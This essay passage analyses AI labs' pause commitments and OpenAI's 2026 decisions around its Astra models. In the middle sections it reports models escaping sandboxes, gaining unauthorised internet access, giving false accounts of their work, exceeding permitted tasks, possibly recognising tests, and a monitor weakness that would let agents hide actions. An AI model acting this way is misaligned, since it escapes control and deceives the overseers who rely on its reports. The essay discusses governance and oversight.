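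*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should pause now because they have already passed signs that would have seemed alarming in 2020, such as models that appear deceptive or pretend to share their developers' aims. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a trigger for 2020 is easy to write once you know what happened afterwards, and the companies never promised to stop at these signs. Still, it shows how easily people can get used to a sign that they never wrote down as a reason to stop.

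One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested making something that would work as an alarm, finding a solution that didn't need one, or changing the circumstances. If-then commitments are an attempt to make an alarm. While the danger is still hypothetical, people agree that a certain test result will count as a warning, so that nobody has to be the first to call it serious when it comes.

Another reply is that people do not always need to agree about the danger before they act. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and a company can pause its own training without persuading anybody else. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when the full measure requires many rivals to give up something valuable at once.

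### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both had to decide in 2026 whether to keep to costly safety measures.

| Announced | Decision | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Outside pressure from competitors |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that lacks stronger security | A trigger stated in advance |
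| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training | Mainly an incident |
| 1 September | OpenAI restricts Astra's hacking abilities before release | A trigger stated in advance |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | An incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests, with no published threshold |

Anthropic originally pledged to pause training temporarily if its scaling outran its ability to follow its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this pledge with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

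Anthropic eased its AI safety restrictions partly because of competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the revised policy, Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By the end of May, it had revised the policy three more times.

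The executive's argument was reasonable, because if one careful company pauses, a less careful one may take the lead. Karnofsky had suggested an "escape clause" that would release a company from its promise if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. But competition was already intense in 2023, and a pledge to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing. The pledge was not time-consistent, in the sense used for speed limits, because the company later preferred to replace it.

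OpenAI's first response to Astra was close to what Karnofsky had proposed. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It paused work on the model that lacked stronger security controls without waiting for proof, and it began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. This was a buffer in practice, and the evidence soon became stronger.

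OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the two-week training pause to both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, linked the pause only to the incident. The incident was probably the main cause, since OpenAI had stopped many research runs immediately after it. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The new monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it checked.

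On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra had escaped a browser's security barriers and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI still began releasing it two days later, which the framework allows if the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, and it added monitors that could stop unauthorised actions.

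It is hard to judge from outside whether this was enough. In tests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards would still have to catch about one request in 12. In another test, Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 per cent of the time. That result is encouraging, but Astra may have recognised that it was being tested.

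OpenAI paused training in September after another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company cut off internet access for training and had teams of agents try to break out of the new system. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. Training resumed on 1 October.

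*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes gave a false account of what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had safety standards before the tests but had not published a score that would block a release, so outsiders cannot tell whether it shelved the model because of a fixed trigger or a judgement made afterwards.

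OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that a Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue agents that week. It also reports that OpenAI described the shelving as separate from the training pause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Neither report shows that this pressure changed the decision, though a company would have little reason to admit that it did.

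OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) described GPT-6.1 as a model the company had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI planned to reuse the same base model for later versions, and it has since sold access to GPT-6.2 Astra. The company also introduced "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

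These decisions are evidence that companies will act on some warnings, but much weaker evidence that they would take the full measure. OpenAI accepted delays of a few weeks and the loss of one product, a far smaller sacrifice than stopping indefinitely while its rivals continue. Anthropic withdrew its promise to make that larger sacrifice. The public record also depends heavily on what companies disclose, so a trigger that leaders quietly ignored might not appear in it.

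### Ways to raise follow-through

Outside evaluators make it harder for a company to overlook its own trigger. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its product safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not verified this. Evaluators can publish a warning, but they usually can't make a company act on it, and they may depend on that company for future access.

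A law can add a penalty for breaking a promise. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that company frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Those laws now influence the companies in turn. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The main weakness is that a company that sets its own threshold can also raise it. California's law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge. A legal duty would do more to make companies follow through if a regulator set the trigger and could order a halt, but the regulator would need the technical skill to choose a sensible trigger.

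Agreements among rivals address the reason Anthropic's executive gave. If each company promises to stop on condition that the others do, stopping no longer means giving up the lead, so each has less reason to break the promise. If five companies instead decide independently, and each has an 80 per cent chance of stopping when a trigger is met, the chance that all five stop is only 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. That is below the threshold in the base example if one company can cause the whole loss by continuing.

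*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes a treaty of this kind between states, whose commitments take effect when certain dangerous capabilities appear. Its supporters expect each country to check on the others out of self-interest. One respondent asked whether this meant racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. The treaty would have to set its triggers early enough for inspectors to confirm that everyone had stopped, and a single country that refused to sign could give the others a reason to leave. Rai reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other industry leaders in September in calling for slower development, and takes this as evidence that rivals will cooperate. But a joint call is much easier to make than an agreement that inspectors can enforce.

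Assigning authority beforehand reduces the number of people who have to agree during a crisis. OpenAI already does this on a small scale. When its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the report is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they haven't confirmed a breach.

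Whether work stops after an alarm can depend heavily on the default. Suppose a company's leaders fail to reach a decision after half of all alarms, and are equally likely to stop or continue when they do reach one. If stopping requires a decision, work stops after 25 per cent of alarms. If work stops automatically unless they decide to continue, it stops after 75 per cent. The automatic rule also stops three times as many safe systems after false alarms, which is acceptable if each halt is short and an expert can quickly lift it.

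Whoever assigns the authority can usually take it back, which weakens this approach. OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety group's advice, and an engineer may hesitate to stop an expensive training run if managers punished the last person who did. Authority given to somebody outside the company would be harder to withdraw, but that person would need daily access to the company's systems to act within 30 minutes.
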